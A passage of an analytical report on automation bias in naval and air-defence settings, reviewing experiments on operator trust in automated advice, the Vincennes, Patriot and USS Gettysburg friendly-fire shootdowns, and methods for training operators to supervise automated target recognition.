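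Domain shift is therefore a problem for operators as well as for models. The model's accuracy can fall in a day, but the operator's habits will probably take longer to change, especially since the scores on the screen may stay high. Habits can also carry over between systems. At least one study found that drivers who began with a more capable automated system placed the same trust in others that might be less capable. A sailor who changes ships might likewise trust a new sonar as much as the old one.

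### Speed and time pressure in the Tomahawk experiments

Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, tested some of these effects on the naval task of redirecting Tactical Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. When a new target appears, the operator has to decide which missile to divert. The US Navy expected as many as 128 missiles in one strike.

In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain trained 64 undergraduates for about an hour and a half and gave them a printed table of missiles and targets. Each student chose a missile twice, once from the plain table and once with shaded circles showing how the software rated each candidate. Half of the students had intelligence that the software's algorithm could not take into account, which made its recommendation wrong.

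The students decided faster with the recommendations but were no more accurate overall. They gave more wrong answers when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right. They spent no longer on wrong recommendations than on right ones, which suggests that many didn't stop to weigh the intelligence against the software's choice. However, the students with wrong recommendations also had more information to combine, which may have caused some of the extra errors. Cummings and Guerlain accept that their test does not establish cause and effect.

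Cummings and Guerlain also cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots with correct advice did better than those without any, and pilots with wrong advice did worse. That is stronger evidence that the advice itself misled people. In Cummings and Guerlain's next prototype, the software listed the missiles that could reach the target but no longer recommended one.

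In a later experiment from Cummings's laboratory, *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues asked 16 people, mostly students, to match missiles to missions in five minutes. Participants could work by hand or ask the software for a plan, which always met the fixed requirements but was usually not the best possible. In one of the two sessions, new orders reversed the priorities with 90 seconds left. The time pressure doubled the odds that participants would call on the software more often (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.4), and their scores did not fall measurably.

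Using automation more can be a sound choice rather than a sign of automation bias. With 90 seconds left, it made sense to accept a workable plan from the software, and the participant with the best score under pressure did so and then reassigned two missiles. Some participants refused to use the software because they did not know the algorithm and expected to do better by hand. They seemed to suffer most when the orders changed. Several people said afterwards that they should have used the software but had been under too much pressure to think of it. Time pressure can therefore lead to too little reliance as well as too much, although 16 people are too few to show how often.

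Whether a hurried operator's reliance on automated advice becomes bias depends on what information the operator ignores. Boussemart and colleagues describe earlier research in which people under time pressure worked faster, concentrated on what seemed most important and ignored the rest. If a convoy is waiting and a mine-hunting crew has half the usual time for each alert, a second look at the sonar shadow may be the first check the crew skips, even though it might show that the model is wrong.

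### Experience with AI in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn studied whether people who know more about AI rely on it more sensibly. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as its wing tips and tail. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

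In most of these rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice on it and could then change it. They read that the adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that it had either completed extensive testing and training or was still undergoing them. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right or wrong.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

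The curve measures reliance in general, including switches from a wrong answer to a right one, so the drop to 16% could reflect either good judgement or reluctance to take advice. The drop is also based on few people, since three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that reached 0.86. Accuracy is a better test. Among participants who had done badly in practice, those who knew least about AI improved their answer in about half of the switches it prompted, compared with nearly 70% for those who knew most. This supports the idea that knowledge of AI helps people tell good advice from bad, at least when they cannot do the task well themselves.

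Participants who had got every practice aircraft right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who had got none right. When a navy introduces a new system, skilled operators may therefore be the hardest to persuade, even when the system is correct. Among people with little trust in AI, extensive testing of the algorithm made little difference, so good test results may not be enough to convince a sailor who already distrusts the system.

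### The West Point experiment

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only for AI advice given in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

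| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected correct AI advice, by the researchers' count | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted chance of following wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The two groups hardly differed in how often they rejected correct advice.

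These percentages are easy to misread because their denominators seem to include every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the participant. Kahn and colleagues describe counting only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. However, 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, with AI advice in 44% of those rounds, make about 519 trials, almost exactly the 516 in the table. The same calculation for the civilians gives about 1,580.

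About half the advice was wrong, so cadets followed about 8% of the wrong advice they received and civilians about 18%. These rates are close to the estimates adjusted for practice score, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex, which come from 870 trials with wrong advice. The 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians. The adjusted estimates are about twice the raw figures mainly because they exclude trials with correct advice, and the adjustment itself made little difference.

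The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. The researchers counted a rejection whenever the AI was right and the participant did not switch. If the totals include trials in which the two agreed, a cadet who was right from the start and had the AI agree would count as averse to algorithms. Cadets were right so often in practice that most of the 229 cases could be of this kind. They probably had fewer wrong answers to correct than the civilians did, yet seem to have switched after correct advice about as often, so they may have accepted a larger share of the corrections they needed. Kahn and colleagues note that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

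Cadets also seemed to pay attention to evidence of reliability. They switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing, and whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Civilians responded about equally to all the advisers. But the advice was right only about half the time however the adviser was described, so the experiment could not show whether anyone's trust matched an adviser's real accuracy.

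### Whether training explains the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's education in AI and military decision-making made the cadets less prone to automation bias, though they say they cannot prove it. The experiment compared cadets with civilians and had no group of untrained cadets, so other differences between the two groups could also explain the cadets' lower bias.

Differences in skill at the task could explain the gap. The civilians scored 52% in practice, about what they would have got by guessing between the two possible answers. Someone who is guessing has little reason to defend a first answer, and it is sensible for them to take advice from a tool that has supposedly been tested extensively. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because five practice aircraft are a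 crude measure of skill. Nearly one in five people who guessed would get at least four right.

The same analysis offers little support for AI education as the cause. Once group membership was taken into account, people with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice. The analysis could have missed a curved relationship like the one in the nine-country survey, because it tested for a straight-line one. The cadets' decision-making habits might also matter more than their knowledge of AI, but the experiment did not measure those habits.

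Selection could also explain the difference between the cadets and the civilians. West Point has a demanding admissions process, while the civilians needed only to have attended a university in one of nine countries. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 completed the survey for a small amount of course credit, and they may have been more interested or more careful than the rest.

The two groups also answered at different times. The civilians answered in 2022, and by 2025 millions of people had used chatbots that give confident wrong answers. On balance, cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the civilians agreed. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap in time matters little because the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology. Their argument is reasonable for identifying the aircraft but weaker for deciding whether to believe an AI. Testing the same cadets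 before and after their AI courses, alongside others who had not yet taken them, would measure the effect of training much better.

The results also apply only partly to ships. The cadets were future Army officers at a computer, with no watch to stand and no lives at stake. They used the AI for a few minutes and never learned during the test whether its advice was right. A sonar operator may use one system for months, find it right almost every time, and become less vigilant. The experiment also left out errors of omission, because the AI always gave an answer when it was present. At most, the results show that some military students can resist wrong advice in a short exercise, which is encouraging but provides little evidence of how operators would behave six hours into a night watch.

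### When intervening does harm

Over-trust is a problem only if the person would have done better than the machine. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) uses aircraft carrier catapult launches as an example of a case where the machine does better. The pilot of an F/A-18 fighter keeps both hands off the control stick during launch while the flight computer sets the angle the aircraft needs to climb away safely. The Navy instructs pilots in its flight manual to stay "out of the loop" but watch the launch closely.

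According to Plane & Pilot's *Making Traps*, the aircraft goes from rest to nearly 200 knots in about two seconds, and the pilot holds on to a pair of handles. A pilot holding the stick could move it too far and start an oscillation after take-off, in which each late correction makes the next swing worse. The pilot is still responsible for the aircraft, but taking control would make a crash more likely.

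Kahn uses the example to argue that a human in the loop can give a false sense of security. The example is a good argument against a blanket rule that people should always have direct control, but it is less useful as a guide to recognising targets. Every launch has the same aim and much the same physics, so engineers can test the computer thoroughly on the job it will do. A model that classifies ships, however, may encounter a new type of vessel or an unfamiliar coast, and the decision to attack a ship depends on more than recognising it.

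An operator can correct most of a recognition model's errors and still make the final classifications less accurate. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 contacts as hostile or harmless and gets 950 right. An operator reviews them all and corrects 30 of the 50 errors, but also wrongly overrules 5% of the correct answers, about 48 of them. Accuracy falls from 95% to about 93%. With only two possible answers, overruling the model raises accuracy only if the model is wrong in more than half of the cases the operator changes.

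However, accuracy gives all errors equal weight, and errors in decisions about force are rarely equally serious. If the 30 corrections each stopped an attack on a merchant ship and the 48 mistakes each delayed an attack on a warship, a commander on patrol might gladly accept the lower accuracy, but if missiles were already heading for the commander's ship, one of those delays could be fatal.

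## Shootdowns involving automated air defences

Air-defence crews may have only minutes, sometimes less, to decide whether a radar track is an attacker. American crews got this decision wrong aboard the cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988, at Army Patriot missile batteries in 2003, and aboard the cruiser USS Gettysburg in 2024. Both cruisers used Aegis, and Patriot is the Army's counterpart on land. These automated systems classified aircraft by applying rules that engineers had written to measurements such as speed, position and course. They did not learn from examples, as a modern machine-learning model for target recognition does.

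Both systems also use Identification Friend or Foe (IFF). The ship or battery sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder on a friendly military aircraft replies automatically. A correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is harder to interpret. An enemy missile doesn't reply, and neither does a friendly jet with a broken transponder. The ship's own equipment can also lose a friendly jet's correct reply.

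### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues report in their Georgetown study of automation bias that the ship's Aegis system worked correctly. Its data showed a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending, as an attacker might.

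The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the same time. Intelligence had pointed to an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, USS Stark, the year before. According to the Navy's 1988 investigation, the captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning that the aircraft might be a threat.

Vincennes is the standard example of a crew rejecting correct automated data, but Kahn and colleagues write that the crew did not seem to recognise the information, so "rejecting" may be too strong. A sailor who reads the altitude correctly but disbelieves it needs more trust in the system. More trust would not help a sailor who expects an attack and misreads the altitude, but a clearer display or a second reader might. The Navy's investigators evidently thought the display was part of the problem, since they recommended an option to show altitude on the ship's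 large screens.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing its crew of two, and a US Navy jet, killing its pilot. In both cases the system misidentified the aircraft and the crews accepted its classification. Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, so the battery's crew believed they were under attack. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

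The Tornado's transponder had failed to identify it as friendly. According to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, the Patriot crew apparently lacked sufficient training and a piece of equipment that might have prevented the shootdown.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode because ballistic missiles leave so little time to respond. In this mode, Patriot fires unless someone stops it. But Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and an operator, who could have refused, confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track.

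Major General Michael Vane, the commander of Fort Bliss, was worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation" and asked the Army Research Laboratory for help. Laboratory staff spent most of the summer and autumn of 2004 reading documents, interviewing people who knew the system and watching crews train. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) summarises the results. The staff advised the Army to redefine the operators' role so that they really oversaw the system, and to reconsider how much expertise the job required. Hawley and colleagues use "positive human control" for firing decisions that rest on conscious problem solving, which excludes pressing the button only because the screen shows a missile.

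The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, blamed a chain of human and machine failures, including displays, software and operating rules that did not suit the mission. Its full report is classified, but Hawley and colleagues quote recommendations to give operators more awareness and control of engagements and to train them on confusing scenarios with surprises. More control alone would probably have changed little, because the operators who confirmed wrong tracks could already reject them but also needed practice at noticing when to do so.

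The number of friendly aircraft made the task harder. The flyingpenguin blog post *Hegseth Bans AI Safety, Three F-15E Shot Down by Friendly Fire* gives figures, apparently from the Defense Science Board, of 41,000 friendly flights and nine threats. If a system caught every threat and wrongly labelled only one friendly flight in a thousand as hostile, it would raise 41 false alarms and nine correct ones, so 18% of its warnings would be right. No single battery tracked all those flights, and two aircraft were actually lost, so the system and its crews did much better than in this example. Still, as with rare mines, a hostile label deserves suspicion when almost everything in the sky is friendly, but Patriot crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system.

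### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Gettysburg ran air defence for the strike group around the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The group was in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing missiles and drones at ships. The Navy released its 152-page investigation in December 2025 with many conclusions blacked out, and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reconstructs the evening from it.

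The carrier launched strikes on Yemen at around 5 p.m. on 21 December. Link 16, the data network that tells ships and aircraft where friendly units are, was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The Houthis responded sooner than the Navy expected, and commanders switched some strike jets to defending the ships. Gettysburg's captain was surprised enough to call his superiors about it.

The jets were returning to land as one watch handed over to the next in the cruiser's combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), the cruiser had reduced its main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, its IFF was malfunctioning, and an early-warning aircraft overhead also had radar trouble. Observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly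 aircraft had landed. Two F/A-18 Super Hornets appeared on the screens as "unknown", and the team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

Gettysburg fired two missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. The crew of the first jet ejected just before a missile hit it. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind a second jet. The cruiser had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

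At 11:25 the strike group's legal adviser noticed friendly markings on a supposed missile, and then a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." The group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. An immediate order might have stopped the second shot but probably not the first.

The sailors on watch did not know their IFF was failing. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which quotes the investigation at length, describes repeated faults during the deployment. Sometimes the equipment showed stale information, and sometimes it showed no secure military replies. Crew members had not properly reported these failures up the chain of command.

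An invented example shows why this matters so much. Suppose there are ten friendly aircraft near the ship for every enemy missile, and a working IFF misses 2% of friendly replies. A missile never replies, so the chance that a silent track is a missile is

1 ÷ (1 + 10 × 0.02) = 83%

If the IFF is failing and misses half of the friendly replies, the chance is

1 ÷ (1 + 10 × 0.5) = 17%

The track looks the same on the screen whether or not the crew's IFF is working. A crew that wrongly believes it is working will be fairly sure the track is a missile when it is probably a friendly jet.

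Gettysburg's crew had also had little practice with the ships and aircraft they were protecting. The ship had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had rejoined it in the Red Sea three days before the shootdown. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. One strike group official told investigators that the participants just moved down a list and had no chance to try something else when a method failed. Gettysburg's crew took no part in planning that night's strikes, and members of the ship's combat team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or return.

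Investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found that people at several levels could have prevented it. They also faulted crew members for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, as Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means that sailors who see a problem keep saying so until someone acts.

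Few of the investigators' recommendations are public. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, advised the Navy to send the report to dozens of units so that they could change their practices. Since the shootdown, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting defects in Aegis. An officer told TWZ that the IFF problem had affected other types of ship as well as cruisers.

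Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, months before the Navy published its findings. In his version, one operator on Gettysburg received a friendly IFF reply from the jet before the ship reduced its radar coverage. Another recognised the jet by its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but the report got stuck in the computer. Eyer also writes that the ship's software had known faults that delayed identity messages, and that nobody had told the crew.

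His sources are anonymous, and the published findings do not confirm what the individual operators saw. But they do confirm faults in the IFF and in the Link 16 messages that carry an aircraft's position and identity, so his account is at least plausible. If it is right, two sailors identified the aircraft correctly but that information never reached the captain.

### How the Army ran Patriot and the Navy ran Aegis

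Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis to argue that an organisation's policies can create or reduce automation bias. The manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes work in nearly the same way on both systems.

The Army and the Navy used these modes differently. The Army preferred automatic operation because it was faster, and critics said that its training emphasised rote drills over judgement. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged crews to trust it. The Navy had several qualified sailors identify a track, and they could do this by hand even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. It warned in its training material that parts of the system could fail, and stressed the responsibility of the people on watch.

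The study appeared in November 2024, a month before Gettysburg fired on the Super Hornets, and the shootdown weakens its argument. Investigators found that a Navy crew had too much confidence in its system's output, much the same fault that critics had found in Patriot crews. The captain made the decision himself, but he based it on a tactical picture that Aegis, IFF and Link 16 had helped to build. A preference for human decisions protects a crew against a bad recommendation to fire, but it helps much less when the information that would identify a friendly jet is missing.

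The evidence that the Navy taught scepticism is also fairly weak. Kahn and colleagues quote a training manual from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it cannot show what that crew had learned. The manual warns trainees that IFF may be malfunctioning and tells them to send as many aircraft as possible to a contact that does not answer. But if time is short, they must assume that the contact is an enemy. Under that rule, the ship will fire even if a sailor doubts the IFF. Eyer describes a similar rule on the night of the Gettysburg incident, when ships under air attack were to destroy anything they had not positively identified as friendly.

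The number of shootdowns does not show which service ran its system better. Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in one short campaign, while the two Aegis cases are 36 years apart. A fair comparison would require knowing how many friendly aircraft each system tracked and how long the crews had to decide.

It would also need a rate for people without such systems, because they also shoot down friendly aircraft. A Kuwaiti fighter is suspected of shooting down three American F-15Es in March 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. That December, an American F-16 went down after another US aircraft targeted it (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*).

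A narrower version of the argument by Kahn and colleagues is more convincing. Default modes, drills and rules about silent contacts determine in advance what a crew will do when it is unsure and has no time. An organisation can change all three without modifying the software.

### Which causes training could have removed

Militaries can be quick to blame the crew. *Machine Failing* (2024) recounts that the Navy initially blamed the crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain after it hit an oil tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died, but later investigations pointed to problems with the navigation software. In a review of the crash, the Navy criticised designers for adding automation without considering operators used to older equipment.

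The table sorts the main causes of the three shootdown cases by whether better training could plausibly have removed them.

| Case | Training could have helped | Equipment | Procedure and command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Misreading the aircraft's altitude and identity under stress | No altitude on the large screens | Warnings that led the crew to expect an attack |
| Patriot | Confirming the system's classification without questioning it | Wrong classifications, a failed transponder, a missing piece of equipment | Automatic engagement as the default |
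| Gettysburg | Not pressing doubts, not knowing the group's routines | Faults in IFF and Link 16 | Unreported faults, a poorly shared plan, no prompt cease-fire order |

Training could have helped most in the Patriot shootdowns. The crews' equipment misled them, but they had the authority to wait, and waiting would probably have prevented the Tornado shootdown. Waiting is dangerous if the track really is a missile, so crews also have to learn how many seconds they can safely wait. They cannot learn this from drills in which every track labelled hostile really is hostile.

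The Gettysburg case is harder to classify. Training could not have repaired the IFF system, but sailors who had practised with a failing one might have looked for other evidence before identifying the jets as missiles. They would first have had to know or suspect that their own system was failing, which they could have learned from a fault report at the start of the watch.

Commanders senior to the ship's crew also had reasons for concern. According to a Business Insider story reposted by Ubirata Online, the Navy found "significant degradation" early in the deployment in the system that lets Gettysburg work with other units. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, acknowledged that he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's equipment and proficiency. The shortage of training was also partly a command problem, because a refuelling ship would have given the crew eight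 more days at sea with the group, and the crew could not provide one.

Penalties for individuals can therefore address only some of the causes. A senior Navy official told reporters that the penalties could include making sailors requalify to stand watch, according to Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. Requalifying may make those sailors better at their jobs, but a replacement crew with the same IFF software and no warning about it would face much the same danger.

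### What carries over to machine learning

Because Aegis and Patriot follow written rules, engineers can often trace a wrong identification to a particular rule, setting or fault in the code. The Navy did this with the IFF software after Gettysburg. A learned model can misclassify an aircraft without any fault in its code. Engineers may have to correct it by collecting new examples and retraining it, which can introduce other errors. The three cases are therefore a poor guide to how often a learned model would make mistakes, or what kind.

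These shootdowns are a better guide to the operator's position. A crew supervising a learned model would have no more time than the crews of Vincennes or the Patriot batteries. Most aircraft would still be friendly, and the model's inputs could still fail without anyone noticing. *From Reliability to Fit* warns that relying on AI can also erode the skills people need when it fails. If sailors on a cruiser stop identifying tracks by hand because a model does it well, they will be out of practice when they have to do it themselves.

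Machine learning might also have helped Gettysburg, because a model that recognised a Super Hornet from its radar emissions or a camera image would have provided evidence that did not depend on IFF. But by Eyer's account, an operator on the cruiser had already made that identification, and it was still in the computer when the ship fired.

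## How operators are trained to supervise automated systems

Sailors who search sonar pictures by hand need to know what a mine looks like. Sailors who supervise a model doing the search need to know this too, as well as where the model tends to fail. They have to notice when it is failing and take over the search themselves. They need to trust the model as much as its performance warrants, tell the rest of the crew what they see, and refuse a recommendation they doubt even when a senior officer is waiting for them to accept it. Automation therefore changes what crews have to learn and often makes it harder, as Hawley and colleagues told the US Army after the Patriot shootdowns.

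Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 soldiers who operated Patriot or trained and evaluated its crews, and asked them to rank eight problems by how badly each could damage a mission. Poor understanding of how the system works ranked worst, averaging 6.9 on a scale where 8 was most damaging, while automation bias averaged 3.0. Most of the soldiers thought their training had warned them about automation bias often enough to prevent it. Their confidence is weak evidence, because people who accept a wrong recommendation without thinking seldom notice, and the system's technical specialists worried more about automation bias. The soldiers' top choice is easier to defend, because an operator who doesn't know how a fault changes the display cannot tell that an identification has become unreliable.

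Hawley and colleagues define training as relevant practice with feedback, so a simulator is only a place to train. In many of the Patriot units they watched, crews ran scenarios without an expert to correct them. The Army also tested tasks one at a time, so a trainee could pass every test and still be "clueless" about how to fight an air battle.

### Teaching how the system works and fails

According to the research that Hawley and colleagues review, operators need to learn how reliable a system is, what causes its errors, and which conditions make them more likely. An instructor can teach a sonar operator which conditions a model handles badly only if the navy has tested the model in those conditions. In one line of research, people coped with an imperfect aid if they knew in advance what kind of errors it made, but an aid that was right less than 75% of the time was worse than no aid. The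 75% figure does not apply directly to mine hunting, where a model may be useful even if most of its alerts are wrong.

Operators can learn about a system by reading about it or by using it. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, compared the two methods with 60 university students and staff, most of them experienced video-game players. Each participant flew a simulated aircraft alongside a second one controlled by software that followed fixed rules. The pair had four minutes to identify targets and the weapons some of them carried. Beforehand, 20 participants read a six-page description of the software, 20 flew a practice round with it, and 20 learned only the commands.

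The groups that had read or practised were quicker than the third group to give the dangerous job of identifying weapons to the software's aircraft, which could survive more damage. The third group began to do the same in later rounds. Average scores hardly differed, at 1,287 for the readers, 1,295 for those who had practised and 1,275 for the third group. Eight of the readers said they needed a round or two before they could use what they had read. Some people who had not practised with the software avoided its automatic mode because they did not understand it. Those who had practised used that mode more but reported more effort and frustration.

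Bowers and colleagues sensibly recommend combining documents with practice, but they did not test the combination. Their participants caught up by playing a few more rounds, but a crew in combat may not get that chance. The software also followed written rules, whereas a learned model's behaviour would be much harder to describe in six pages.

### Practising judgement under stress

After the Vincennes shootdown, the US Navy spent about a decade studying how crews make decisions under pressure, in a programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Part of it taught officers to argue against their own conclusions. Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998), in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, call their main exercise the crystal ball. The instructor takes a conclusion, such as that an aircraft is about to attack, and tells the trainee that an infallible crystal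 ball says it is wrong. The trainee has to explain how the evidence could still look as it does. The instructor then rejects that explanation, and the trainee has to find another. The exercise produces a list of the assumptions behind the original conclusion, some of which the crew can check.

Cohen and colleagues drew on interviews with officers about real incidents. In one, an aircraft flew low from the direction of Iran towards an Aegis cruiser and did not answer IFF. Everything suggested an attack except its slow speed, so the air defence officer tried to think of reasons why an attacker would fly slowly. A pilot looking for the ship by eye would fly a search pattern, but this one flew straight. A pilot looking for it by radar would be transmitting, and this one was not. The officer held fire and pointed the ship's fire-control radar at the aircraft as a warning. Its crew immediately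 switched on their transponder, which identified the aircraft as friendly.

This sort of thinking takes time, so the course also taught officers when to stop. It taught them to continue only if the delay is acceptable, a mistake would be serious, and the situation is unfamiliar or doubtful. Less experienced officers tended to think their time was up once the ship was within the official range of the enemy's weapon. Experienced officers considered the range at which this enemy had fired before, and often found they had more time.

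Cohen and colleagues tested a 90-minute version on 40 naval officers and compared them with 20 who had a different class. In one of two simulated scenarios, 77% of the trained officers agreed with an expert about an aircraft's intent, compared with 43% of the others. In the other scenario, training made no difference. The trained officers also listed more evidence against a given conclusion, an average of 1.4 items compared with 0.9. But they had to list this evidence for the test, so the result does not show that they would look for it unprompted. They also took the test on the same day as the training, and the expert whose opinion counted as correct had designed the scenarios.

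In a second study, 35 officers from several services trained for four hours over two weeks. Their agreement with the expert rose from 60% to 81%, again in only one scenario. The study had no untrained group, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from practice with the test. Neither study found that training made officers less sure of their conclusions, which is reassuring for commanders who fear that critical thinking will make crews hesitate.

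In the final TADMUS experiment, 16 teams of six officers each played the air-defence crew of a ship in four half-hour scenarios (Johnston, Fiore and colleagues, 2002, *Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure of Team Decision*). Eight teams received training, and the two senior officers in each of these also had a new decision-support display. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, gives the planned timetable as two and a half hours on decision-making, half an hour on teamwork, and two and a half hours of practice scenarios. After each practice scenario, the team replayed it and picked out examples of good and bad teamwork. An instructor led the first debrief, and the officer playing the captain led the second.

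The trained teams were better at exchanging information, communicating clearly and taking the lead. They also seemed better at backing each other up, but that difference could have been due to chance. The researchers then combined performance with each member's own rating of the workload, after putting both on a common scale:

efficiency = (team's performance − member's workload) ÷ √2

The two senior officers averaged 0.20 in the trained teams and −0.32 in the others. The other four members averaged −0.05 and 0.08, so they gained nothing by this measure. All six members of a team share one performance figure, so any gap between the senior officers and their juniors comes entirely from workload. All six had the training but only the senior officers had the display, so the display is the likelier reason the senior officers' work felt easier. Averaged over all members, the two sets of teams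 differed by less than 0.1.

The trained teams' clearest advantage was in actions they took correctly but late, and late actions may be useless against a missile. The researchers could not assign officers to the two conditions at random, and no team in the comparison had the training without the display. TADMUS therefore provides fair evidence that a few hours of training can improve teamwork and make officers consider more explanations, but much weaker evidence that it helps them make better decisions in time.

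### Practising with failures

Letting operators experience a system's failures is more effective than telling them it can fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some experienced missed alarms during training, while the rest were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced missed alarms later relied less on the alarms and made fewer errors of omission, but they were just as likely to follow a wrong diagnosis.

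The experiment suggests that people learn to distrust the particular function they have seen fail, although it was small and did not involve ships. Sonar operators who practise only on cases where the system missed a mine may search unmarked seabed more carefully but still accept a wrong label. They also need practice with wrong labels, although the experiment does not show that this would be enough.

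An instructor who includes too many failures can also produce algorithm aversion. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, found that an automation failure affects people more strongly than a period of good performance. The instructor should therefore tell trainees that the session contains far more failures than normal service.

Hawley and colleagues support the Defense Science Board's call for surprises in training but point out that a surprise soon becomes routine. After about three uses, trainees recognise a scenario and try to beat it. They may also treat each surprise as an isolated fault instead of learning to expect others they have never met. Instructors therefore need many scenarios for each skill, and a debrief that explains why a decision was right or wrong. Hawley and colleagues based these recommendations on the shootdowns and on general research into expertise,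 and did not test them on crews.

Crews also need degraded-mode drills, in which they work without some of their equipment or with equipment they cannot trust. An instructor could make a simulated IFF miss half of its friendly replies, as in the earlier Gettysburg example, and watch whether anyone notices, reports the fault and looks for other evidence. This would fit into drills that navies already run. Before British warships deploy, the Royal Navy's Fleet Operational Sea Training staff exercise them off Plymouth, simulating fires, floods and equipment failures during mock attacks. Ships from other NATO navies also train there. A crew will notice a fire much sooner than a plausible wrong identification, so the staff would have to record when the false information appeared and how long the crew kept using it.

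### A scored session for a sonar operator

Militaries have long used tactical decision games, in which trainees read about a situation and write orders for experts to debate. Biggs and Anderson (2025), in *Using Tactical Decision Games as a Cognitive Assessment and Development Tool*, note that the experts often give opinions instead of scores, which makes structured feedback difficult. Scoring is easier in sonar training because an instructor who inserts simulated mines into recorded pictures knows the right answers.

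Suppose a session contains 40 contacts. The software raises alerts on 12 mines and 12 harmless objects, and raises none on four other mines and 12 other harmless objects. It is therefore right about 24 contacts and wrong about 16. The trainee examines all 40 and calls each one a mine or harmless. Two ratios describe the result:

- over-trust = software errors the trainee accepts ÷ all software errors
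- under-trust = correct software answers the trainee rejects ÷ all correct software answers

| Type of contact | Number | Operator A's errors | Operator B's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alert | 12 | 0 | 5 |
| False alarm | 12 | 6 | 1 |
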